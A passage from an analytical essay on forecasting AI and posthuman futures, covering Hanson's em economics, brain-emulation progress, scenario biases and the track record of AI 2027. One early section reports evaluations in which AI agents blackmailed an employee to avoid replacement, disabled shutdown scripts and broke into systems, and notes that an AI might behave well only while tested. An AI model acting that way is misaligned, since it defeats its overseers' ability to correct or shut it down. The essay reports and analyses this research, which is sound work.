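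He is right that people who predict a catastrophe need to argue for the extreme version, and that he doesn't need to show that AIs will be safe. But his example is weaker than his logic. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can describe what people consider right, not that it would act on it during a long task with real power. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could understand our morals perfectly and give them no weight.

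### Evidence from today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do as well as what they say. In 2025, Anthropic placed language models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them. Some tried to prevent this by threatening to reveal an employee's secret. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that some models disabled a script that would have shut them down mid-task. Results varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. In some later tests, the resistance disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

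The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved real systems. Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would break into computers as one means to its goal, but the break-in alone doesn't show what goal the agents were pursuing.

These cases support the weak version of Omohundro's thesis, because the behaviour arose in AI systems with fairly ordinary tasks. They are poor evidence for the strong version. The researchers designed situations that left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the results don't show how often a model would behave like this in normal use. The sensitivity to wording also suggests that, in some models, the behaviour came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and not from a settled aim of staying on.

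Drawing conclusions about posthumans is even harder. Today's models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may be repeating those stories rather than reasoning that staying on would help it achieve a goal. A much more intelligent AI might find a better way to achieve its goal, or recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Posthumans might also descend from people. A brain emulation could inherit the fear of death from the person it was copied from, and would then want to survive whether or not survival served any other purpose. Bostrom regards such inheritance as a separate basis for prediction, though copying errors or later enhancement could change the inherited motives.

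### What we could predict for a known goal

A forecaster who knew that the mind's goal was to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible could expect it to want computers, energy, spare parts and protection from interference. Physics also sets some limits. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so a mind confined to the solar system could not run on much more than that. She couldn't predict what the computers would look like, when the mind would build them, or whether it would trade with people or attack them.

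She may even be able to predict some of the engineering without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

But if nearly every goal leads to the same means, we learn almost nothing about a mind's goal by watching it pursue those means. A mind that planned to cure every disease might order the same chips in its first year as one that planned to cover the Earth with computers calculating pi. Bostrom warns that an AI could cooperate with people while that served its goal and turn on them when it no longer did. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a new superintelligence has a goal that is dangerous to us, and that 95% of dangerous minds and 90% of safe ones would start by gathering computers.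 Seeing it gather computers should then raise our estimate of the danger to only about 51%.

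## Can economics and natural selection describe a posthuman society?

A forecaster who can't tell what a new kind of mind will want could start with minds whose wants she already knows, as Robin Hanson does in *The Age of Em* (2016), the fullest attempt so far to describe a posthuman society in detail. His posthumans are brain emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Because ems would begin with human motives, he expects ordinary economics to apply to them. He also argues from natural selection that among minds that compete freely, those that reproduce fastest will eventually outnumber the others, whatever the others want.

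### One change, with the rest of the world held fixed

Hanson first described such a society in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which calls ems "uploads". He wrote that our view of the future usually fades into fog, but that this part looked more like "a crack of dawn". He expected a sudden change whose main effects would depend little on what had happened before it.

Hanson starts by assuming that engineers will make cheap ems before anybody builds human-level AI in another way. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works. Similarly, scientists could copy a brain if they knew how each small unit, such as a neuron, responds to its neighbours, even if they didn't know how the whole brain thinks. Emulation could therefore come first if intelligence is very hard to design. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson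 says that AI researchers with twenty years in their field typically tell him the field has come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in that time. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

He then changes as little else as possible and applies standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences to a world with cheap ems. He wanted the result to read more like a history textbook or business casebook than science fiction. According to a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he said in the book that he expected it to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and to at least 5% unconditionally. If the book is no use in a world without ems, those figures imply about a one-in-six chance that his assumptions hold.

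### How copying drives wages down

The 1994 essay describes a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have no job, spouse or possessions, but it would have all her training and could start work at once. She might agree if she thought the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If wages were high, the copy could instead borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Each copy has the same values and faces the same choice, so copying continues until wages fall to the minimum she would accept.

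An example with invented numbers shows where this ends. Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and running an em costs $10,000 a year, including electricity, cooling and loan repayments. Clients buy more legal work as it gets cheaper, so that with *L* lawyers the wage is

$100,000 × √(1,000/*L*)

The first copy earns $90,000 more than it costs to run. When there are 4,000 lawyers, the wage has fallen to $50,000, but another copy still earns more than it costs to run. Copying stops at 100,000 lawyers, when the wage reaches $10,000. Clients now spend $1 billion a year on lawyers instead of $100 million, although each lawyer earns a tenth of the old wage. If running costs later halve, the wage falls to $5,000 and the number of lawyers rises to 400,000.

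Most ems could refuse such a life without changing the outcome. If 999 out of 1,000 lawyers would not copy themselves for less than $50,000, the one who would accept less could still fill the market, and nearly every lawyer would then be a copy of her.

This is the strongest part of Hanson's forecast because it relies on little more than supply and demand. It does assume that clients accept copies, governments allow copying and nobody controls the supply. Hanson notes that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge far more than it costs them to make another copy. With the numbers above, a family that had the only trained lawyer would earn the most by stopping at 25,000 copies and a wage of $20,000, but a second family with its own trained lawyer could undercut it.

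Human lawyers could hardly live on $10,000, and Hanson expects people to live on investments instead of wages. He thinks the em economy might double every month or so. He bases this partly on his growth modes and partly on the fact that today's factories can fairly quickly produce machines worth as much as the ones they use. An investment that kept pace with monthly doubling would be worth 4,096 times as much after a year. People without investments would gain nothing from this, so in 1994 he advised readers to diversify their assets and governments to tax ems rather than ban them.

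All this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson compares ems to short people, who could kill all the tall people but don't, because they have tall friends and fear that some other group would be next. He accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and speed alone might keep ems and humans apart, since an em running at a thousand times human speed would wait what felt like fifty minutes for a human to finish a three-second sentence.

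### From cities to swear words

The prediction that ems will run at different speeds is nearly as firm as the one about wages, because paying for more hardware can make the same program run faster. The speed of a typical em is harder to predict. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that speed would be worth little at first, while most colleagues and machines still worked at a human pace.

Hanson expects ems to crowd into dense cities to avoid long communication delays. This follows from the speed of light if ems run much faster than people. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 56 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back, which would feel like nearly a minute to an em running a thousand times faster than a person. A round trip across a city 20 kilometres wide would feel like a fifth of a second.

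He also worked out how small their bodies might be. Shorter limbs can swing faster, so an em thinking 260 times faster than a person would suit a body about 7 millimetres tall. Its brain would use about 16 watts, enough to make the body glow. That calculation assumes the tiny mechanical computers in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, so it is no more reliable than Drexler's chemistry.

Predictions about work rely on facts about human brains. Hanson cites research that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, which means a minute's rest for every ten minutes of work. An employer could avoid these breaks by copying a rested em, letting the copy work for an hour or so and then deleting it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates the idea with a surgeon who sleeps for one night, after which the hospital starts a fresh copy of her whenever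 the last one gets tired. An em could also take a holiday every day and send a thousand copies to work each morning, each remembering a life of constant leisure. The savings would be large, so some employers would surely want to use short-lived copies, but they would need ems who didn't mind being deleted.

Copying ems would produce groups of near-identical relatives. Hanson thinks these clans could handle finance, legal liability and political representation. How their members would get on is much less certain, and in 1994 he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. The book's two pages on how ems would swear have the weakest support, because the starting assumption implies almost nothing about swearing.

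### What natural selection adds

Hanson uses selection to explain why ems would accept hard or short lives. People's values change slowly compared with the world around them, partly because it takes decades to raise a child. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one em in a million belongs to a type that leaves 10% more copies in each generation than the rest. After about 145 generations, this type makes up half the population. That takes about 3,600 years at 25 years per generation, but only about 12 years for ems that copy themselves every month.

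Hanson expects selection to favour ems whose lineages earn the highest long-term return. Ems who simply loved having copies would run out of money. The favoured ems would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, and would regard a copy's deletion as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers where this might lead. Humour, art and play may have evolved partly because they showed others how capable a person was. If minds find ways to prove their abilities with fewer resources, those that still spend time on humour, art and play could lose out to those that only work. In a worse case, uploads replace parts of their minds with more efficient standard modules until nobody conscious is left. Bostrom offers these as possibilities, and thinks only a singleton (a single decision-making power at the highest level,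 such as a world government) could reliably prevent them.

Hanson takes selection furthest in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a model of civilisations spreading between the stars. Each colony builds up resources and then launches *N* seeds, or small colony ships. If *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip, the average number of new colonies per old one is

*G* = *N*/*A*

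Suppose *G* is 2 at the edge of the settled region. Some colonists could leave earlier, with fewer seeds, and still start more than one new colony each. They would pull ahead of the others, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This can continue until *G* falls to 1, when only one seed from each colony survives. Colonists at the frontier therefore put their resources into expansion and have none to spare for a pleasant life.

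The model also predicts that colonists would devote heavy resources to making their seeds tougher. If seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, and a trillion plain ones must set out for one to survive, then only a million would be needed if each could withstand twice the distance, and only a thousand if each could withstand four times the distance.

This argument could hold even if most colonists wanted to stay at home, unlike instrumental convergence, which concerns what each mind has reason to do. It does require that some colonists want to go. Hanson also assumes that colonies differ in their values and may act on them, that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, and that the process lasts a long time. *Space races* replies that ships with a long enough range could settle space in a few generations, leaving selection little time to work. A type with a 10% advantage per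 generation that starts as one in a million would be only 1.6 in a million after five generations.

Failing to find aliens would not easily refute the model. Hanson expects a region that colonists passed long ago to look mostly empty, with unused resources, because the few stragglers would be hurrying to catch up. He also predicts a wall of colonisation at some distance from us and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth, but he says the model needs more work before anyone can tell whether it fits what astronomers see.

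In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict from hard limits and selection because genes, animals and tribes compete with little coordination. If a world government decided who could make copies or leave the solar system, the forecast would depend on that government's goals, which we don't know.

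### Would ems stay human?

The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but tacitly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me". According to a second Econlib post, an agnostic would have given about half the book to the lives of biological humans, whereas Hanson gave them about 2%. Hanson answers that these are complaints about language and emphasis. His answer is reasonable, because a wage forecast requires ems to act like people but not to feel anything. The objection matters more for judging whether the em world would be good.

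The forecast depends more on whether ems would keep acting like people. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the em era would end once researchers could merge minds or substantially modify them, and that what came after was particularly hard to foresee. He thought the era might still last a long time for the ems, and at a thousand times human speed, two calendar years would feel like two thousand. But that speed is also a reason to expect the era to end early, because em neuroscientists would have those two thousand years to learn how to change brains, and competition would reward any change that made workers more productive.

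Hanson's social science has a related weakness. He cites figures on the ages at which painters, novelists and film directors do their best work, and concludes that most working ems will be near their peak age. But those figures describe people with ageing bodies and one career each, and ems would not have ageing bodies or just one career. The claim that employers prefer workers at their best is safer than a prediction of the age at which ems would peak.

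Alexander also doubts Hanson's usual assumption that competition will lead future people to the most efficient institutions. He compares it with the engineer John Watkins's prediction in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. English has kept these inefficient letters for centuries, so Hanson needs to show both that a custom is wasteful and that competition would be strong enough to remove it. Hanson praises Watkins for foreseeing many basic features of life a century later, but Alexander finds only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Hanson also makes a very large number of predictions, and each one adds another chance of error.

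In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander accepts nearly all his claims about what would happen if cheap ems were the next big social change. He says the book claims less expertise on how likely that change is. Other reviewers also had doubts about that likelihood. In *Book review* (2016), Peter McCluskey says the book's most uncertain assumptions are about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand. The writer Calum Chace thought it dogmatic to expect so little from AI before emulation. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that his guess about which comes first is no more dogmatic than the opposite guess.

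### Language models came first

Language models have not yet disproved Hanson's ordering, since they can't do everything people can, but they have made it look much less likely. Their developers gave them broad abilities without copying a brain or working out how to program intelligence by hand. Progress also sped up after the veterans Hanson asked had estimated its rate.

Hanson still defends the forecast, and presented *The Age of EM* again in 2026. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that ems would matter even if software had already taken over most mental work. Software has been gaining on people partly because computers keep improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same computers, so they might win back many jobs. He also thinks brains are better integrated than ordinary software, which is built from separate modules and becomes harder to change as it ages. He considers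 the book relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income at first. He assumes that AI improves gradually across many tasks, and calls the alternative, in which one team suddenly invents a system better at nearly everything, "pretty crazy".

In the same post, he raises his estimate of the chance that the book will be a useful guide from 5% to 80%. The new figure also implies at least an 80% chance that the book is useful if ems do arrive, up from 30%. He argues mostly about whether ems would find work, and says little about their cities or clans. He offers a bet framed in terms of more than *X*% of world income within *D* doublings of the economy, counted from when ems become as cheap as a median worker, but nobody could settle it until he gave values for *X* and *D*.

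Part of Hanson's analysis also applies to language models, even though they aren't brain emulations. A company can copy a trained model as often as it has computers to run it, and doesn't need to find one willing to work for low pay. Competition should then push the price of the work towards the cost of computing and checking it, as in the lawyer example. If only a few companies own good models, they can keep prices higher, like the family in Hanson's analysis that limits its copies. His 1994 remark that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers also fits, since neither early ems nor language models have capable bodies. The chapters on sleep, romance and retirement don't apply, because he derived them from human psychology.

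### How close is brain emulation?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes that cause a brain's outputs, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

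To emulate a brain, scientists must record its activity, map its connections and build a working model from both. Researchers can use a fluorescent calcium signal to follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex and nearly all the neurons in a young zebrafish. Recording is furthest behind on electrical spikes, because nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

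Mapping has advanced further. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of adult fruit flies. The cost fell from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Mammals are harder because their neurons are larger and more intricate, and people have to correct the tracing software's errors. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200 to 300 million for the images and $7 to 21 billion for the corrections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each a map would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell by another factor of 165, as it did from the worm to the zebrafish, the map would still cost about $52 billion.

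Models of the worm can reproduce particular behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fly match the known activity of some circuits. Large computer clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard missing data as the main obstacle. Wiring diagrams rarely show which proteins sit at each connection, so modellers can't tell how strongly one neuron affects another. Nobody knows whether an emulation must also include hormones or glial cells, which support the neurons. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem.

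*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that scientists might faithfully emulate brains of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts simulation of a human brain a few decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about a 50% chance of it by 2064. That is 14 years after the date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI and more than 30 years after Metaculus's.

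AI could make whole brain emulation possible sooner by tracing neurons and designing experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses whether emulation could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer. But an AI able to save decades of neuroscience research could probably do most other mental work too. The first ems would then enter an economy that already had plenty of cheap AI labor, so Hanson's starting assumption would fail even if the emulations worked.

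## Do detailed scenarios inform or mislead?

Suppose a story about the future contains twenty details, and each is 90% likely if all the earlier ones come true. The probability that the whole story comes true is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each detail is 80% likely, the probability falls to about 1%. Hanson makes far more than twenty claims about ems, so his description is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

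A scenario, a connected account of one way the future could go, can be useful even when parts of it are wrong. If the twenty details were independent, 18 of them would come true on average. But scenarios can mislead because people often find a story more convincing when it has more details, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

### Why detail persuades

By the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone:

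P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, respected this rule. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

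Students made the same mistake about disasters. One group put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%. A second group put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a possible cause of a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, and their higher estimate may have been the better one. If so, the scenario would have helped the others too.

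But people also break the rule when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the age condition applied to a different man in the survey, the share fell to 29%, which suggests that the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error.

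Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a Mr. P. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely both are to happen. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a diplomatic break, and thinking of that link raised people's estimates that both would happen. Scenarios also make plans look too safe. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has a 40% chance of failing. But each way of failing looks unlikely, and a writer who follows a single storyline will probably choose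 the one in which the plan works.

One remedy is to challenge each detail separately. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky asks an imaginary futurist who has predicted an arms race with China how he knows it will be China. Another remedy is to count cases. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, though Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, doesn't think this discredits the original findings. A forecaster could imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask how many contain an arms race, then how many of those have China as the rival. Counting this way makes it easy to see that the second number can't be larger than the first.

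### How "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes a related mistake that he calls foreshortening the conditional. A writer begins with a technology that might be possible, describes a consequence that would need urgent attention, and by the end of the sentence treats the technology as certain. Nordmann accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He objects to the further claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

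Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, an 80% chance of putting a million people out of work. The chance that both happen is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. A reader who forgets the "if" will think the chance of those job losses is 80%. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar mistake, in which people also use the probability of an effect given its cause in place of the probability that both occur.

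Nordmann thinks trend charts encourage the slide. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006, and "a similar rate of progress" might bring communication close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that nobody had shown such a trend existed, because steering a device by concentration is different from transmitting a thought.

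The projection turned out better than he expected. In 2023 two American teams used brain implants to turn paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. But the teams decoded signals for moving the mouth and throat, which doesn't require reading thoughts, so his distinction still holds.

Nordmann also criticized Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann answered that a failure to prove something impossible is no reason to take it seriously. He is right logically, but Bostrom's advice has held up better, now that surveys of experts put the median date for such AI around the middle of the century or earlier.

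Nordmann's strongest reason for caution is that attention is scarce, and people who debate immortality have less time for the technologies already in use. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. But an unlikely future can deserve attention if the stakes are high enough. In the earlier example, a $1 precaution against a $50 loss was worth taking if the chance of the loss was above 2%. His complaint is therefore best read as a demand that writers give the probability of the "if" before they discuss the "then".

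### What planners use scenarios for

Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Planners had been using them for those purposes since the 1950s. Before Herman Kahn listed his hundred innovations for the year 2000, he wrote scenarios at RAND to make officials think through how a nuclear war might begin and what they would do next.

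Planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, adapted the method for business. In the early 1970s they saw that oil-exporting countries had good reasons to limit production, and they gave managers stories in which the oil price jumped. It did in late 1973, and Shell's managers had already considered how to respond. This is the method's most famous success, but much of the evidence comes from people who worked on it. Nobody can know how Shell would have done without the stories. Wack's purpose was to change what managers took for granted, so a scenario could succeed even if its date was wrong.

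In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity that Hanson organised, Mitchell Porter proposed collecting all the Singularity scenarios, including those in which no Singularity happens, and finding the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption answers a question, such as whether machines can reach human intelligence. The questions form the axes of a matrix, and each cell represents one combination of answers. If a cell is empty, nobody has developed a scenario with that combination.

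Such a matrix soon gets too big to use. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. A planner can cross out contradictory cells, such as one with an intelligence explosion but no AI able to do research. Vinge replied that scenario work is often more powerful when it concentrates on three or four cases, but he found the larger matrix attractive for a subject like this one.

He also showed how people can use a scenario to work out what to watch for. He imagined having to explain in 2050 why it had been obvious all along that no Singularity would happen. His explanation was that the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount of usefulness.

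Vinge then suggested signs that people in 1998 could look for. If programmers kept specifying every step of their software, he would bet on this failure. If the most powerful systems became unpredictable and easier to describe in biological terms, he would expect the Singularity, and he thought this might be visible in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, began to win major image recognition contests in 2012. That is some evidence for the second path, and of a kind Vinge had described in advance.

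Writing a scenario down also helps check whether its parts fit together. Suppose a writer assumes that AI companies will earn $50 billion in 2026 and that their revenue will triple every year. By 2030 they would be earning about $4 trillion, more than 3% of the world's current annual output. The writer then has to explain who is paying and what those customers have stopped buying. A forecaster who gave only a date for AGI would not have to answer these questions.

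### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe future suffering, and wrote the essay for a workshop on short fictional histories. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, assumed his description was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He thought most authors instead choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it.

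He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected. The table sorts some of his predictions by kind.

| Prediction | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023, and revenue covers this within about a year | Quantitative | Roughly right |
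| Nobody trains substantially bigger models in 2024 | Quantitative | Wrong, though companies did put more effort into efficiency |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industrial | Wrong, because the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| In 2025 developers improve answers by letting models work for longer | Qualitative | Right |
| AI assistants do serious economic work in 2026 | Qualitative | Right |
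| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, which leads to useful agents | Qualitative | AI played it well in 2022, and agents came from other training |
| The United States and China fight over chips by 2024 | Political | Right, but export controls began in 2022 |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Political | Wrong |
| The internet splits into four territories with their own censorship and propaganda by 2026 | Political | Wrong |

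His best predictions were about what engineers would try next. He told Collier that he had looked at the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while working on a problem, and several such models can check one another's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build agents in much the same way. He also said he was lucky to get so many of the years right.

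He was less accurate about how quickly training would become more efficient. He expected that by 2025 better methods would cut the computing needed to train a large model to a tenth of the 2020 amount. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimated, the computing needed fell to 1/243 of that amount. The true reduction is hard to measure and may depend on the size of the model, but he probably underestimated it by a wide margin. The error had little effect on the story's accuracy because its events didn't depend much on the exact figure.

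The political predictions failed for a different reason. In 2021 many technology companies were moderating political speech more strictly, and Kokotajlo expected that to continue. He predicted that they would use AI to influence people's opinions and that their opponents would build separate networks, including a "Christian Coalition" with its own email and payment systems. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others moved to the right, which he could not have predicted from any knowledge of language models.

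He told Collier that his propaganda prediction was probably wrong, but that the effect could be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. That may be true, but it makes the prediction impossible to score. He also admits that his predictions about chip factories were too vague to show exactly how wrong he was.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists several mistakes. Alexander later worked with him, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's record is still impressive compared with those of the futurists scored earlier, most of whom had trouble with much shorter claims. But people remember this scenario because it did well, and nobody seems to have scored the others from the same workshop. If fifty people each wrote a scenario, the best would look good even if none of them had much forecasting skill.

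Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That is a fair reply to anyone who mocks a single mistake, but it doesn't provide a baseline for judging his accuracy, because nobody seems to have asked other informed people the same questions at the time. The same seems to be true of Kahn's hundred forecasts.

The exercise also led him to questions he might otherwise have missed. While writing about 2026, he realised that chatbots would need some account of what they were and what they wanted, and that people and chatbots would shape this account together. He says he thought of this only because the story had reached that point. A forecasting tournament could have scored predictions about it only after someone had thought to ask the question.

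### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027, a longer scenario in the same style. A fictional American company automates coding early in 2027 and uses its AI to speed up research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Chinese agents steal one of the company's models, and the two countries race to build more advanced AI. The story then splits into two endings. In one the company presses on and its AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control of its AI.

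The scenario was again written one period at a time, starting from the present. According to a summary that Manuel, a reader, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its sources included extrapolated trends, expert feedback and wargames, in which people play the companies and governments. A wargame can reveal a rival's response that the story had ignored, but not how often real governments would respond that way, since the players are usually people who already think about AI.

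The title encouraged the slide that Nordmann describes. Alexander subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" because Kokotajlo's median had already moved later. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never happens. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster gives an 85% chance that 2027 is wrong.

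AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) checked the first part of the scenario and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the scenario predicted a 20-point rise in a measure and it rose by 13, for example, that measure would score 65%.

The result depends on how one averages. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives 58 to 66% when each category counts equally. When each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. It favors the lower figures because a category with many similar predictions could otherwise dominate the average. That concern is reasonable, but the choice moves the dates by many months. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication.

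| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

These dates assume the pace stays the same. The authors expected spending on computing and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly later, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI's own contribution made up for the slowdown.

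One of the measures, how much AI speeds up programmers, shows how a wrong starting estimate can make progress look slow. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools. AI Futures Project replied to a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks the speed-up is 10% at the start of the year and will be 20% at the end, but it actually goes from zero to 10%. The speed-up has grown by as much as predicted, but it seems not to have grown at all when measured from the forecaster's starting estimate.

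A later update to the grading reported that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that their valuations had roughly caught up with it. The task time horizon also grew quickly in 2026. A grade for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the pace in 2027, especially because the scenario's main claim is that the pace will change.

Nobody can grade the story's political events this way, because a government either steals a model or doesn't. These events also depend on one another, so if China never steals the model, the race that follows needs another cause. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also mixes technical and political claims. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.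 The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and this miss weakens the essay's argument about how a country could keep its lead. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later.

### The argument over the timeline model

The date in AI 2027 came partly from a mathematical model of the task time horizon. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. Much of the criticism concerned one version, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together take

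*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

so the horizon becomes infinite after 10*T* months, whatever it was at the start.

Assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last makes the model surprisingly insensitive to data on an AI's current horizon. If the first doubling time *T* is 4.5 months, an AI with a 15-minute horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 28 months. An AI with a 15-millisecond horizon, 60,000 times shorter, would take about 42 months, only 14 months longer. With a constant doubling time, the first AI would need about 42 months and the second about 114. A forecast from the accelerating version therefore depends mostly on the 10% assumption.

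The reply to titotal's critique corrected some errors that titotal had found but defended the idea of acceleration. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible. It also said that going from one-year to two-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

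These are good reasons to consider an accelerating curve, but they don't show that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time instead of 2%. At 2%, the doublings would take 50*T* in total, or almost 19 years. The forecast also gave weight to versions without acceleration, so the criticism doesn't refute all of it, but it does show that the model's many simulated runs made the date look better supported than the evidence justified.

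AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model's date for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, and in January the group published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its dates had changed. Readers can see the revision as a failed prediction or as a proper response to evidence. Either way, only people who had planned around the single year in the title, rather than the sequence of events, would have had to change their plans.

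### A slower story and the official ones

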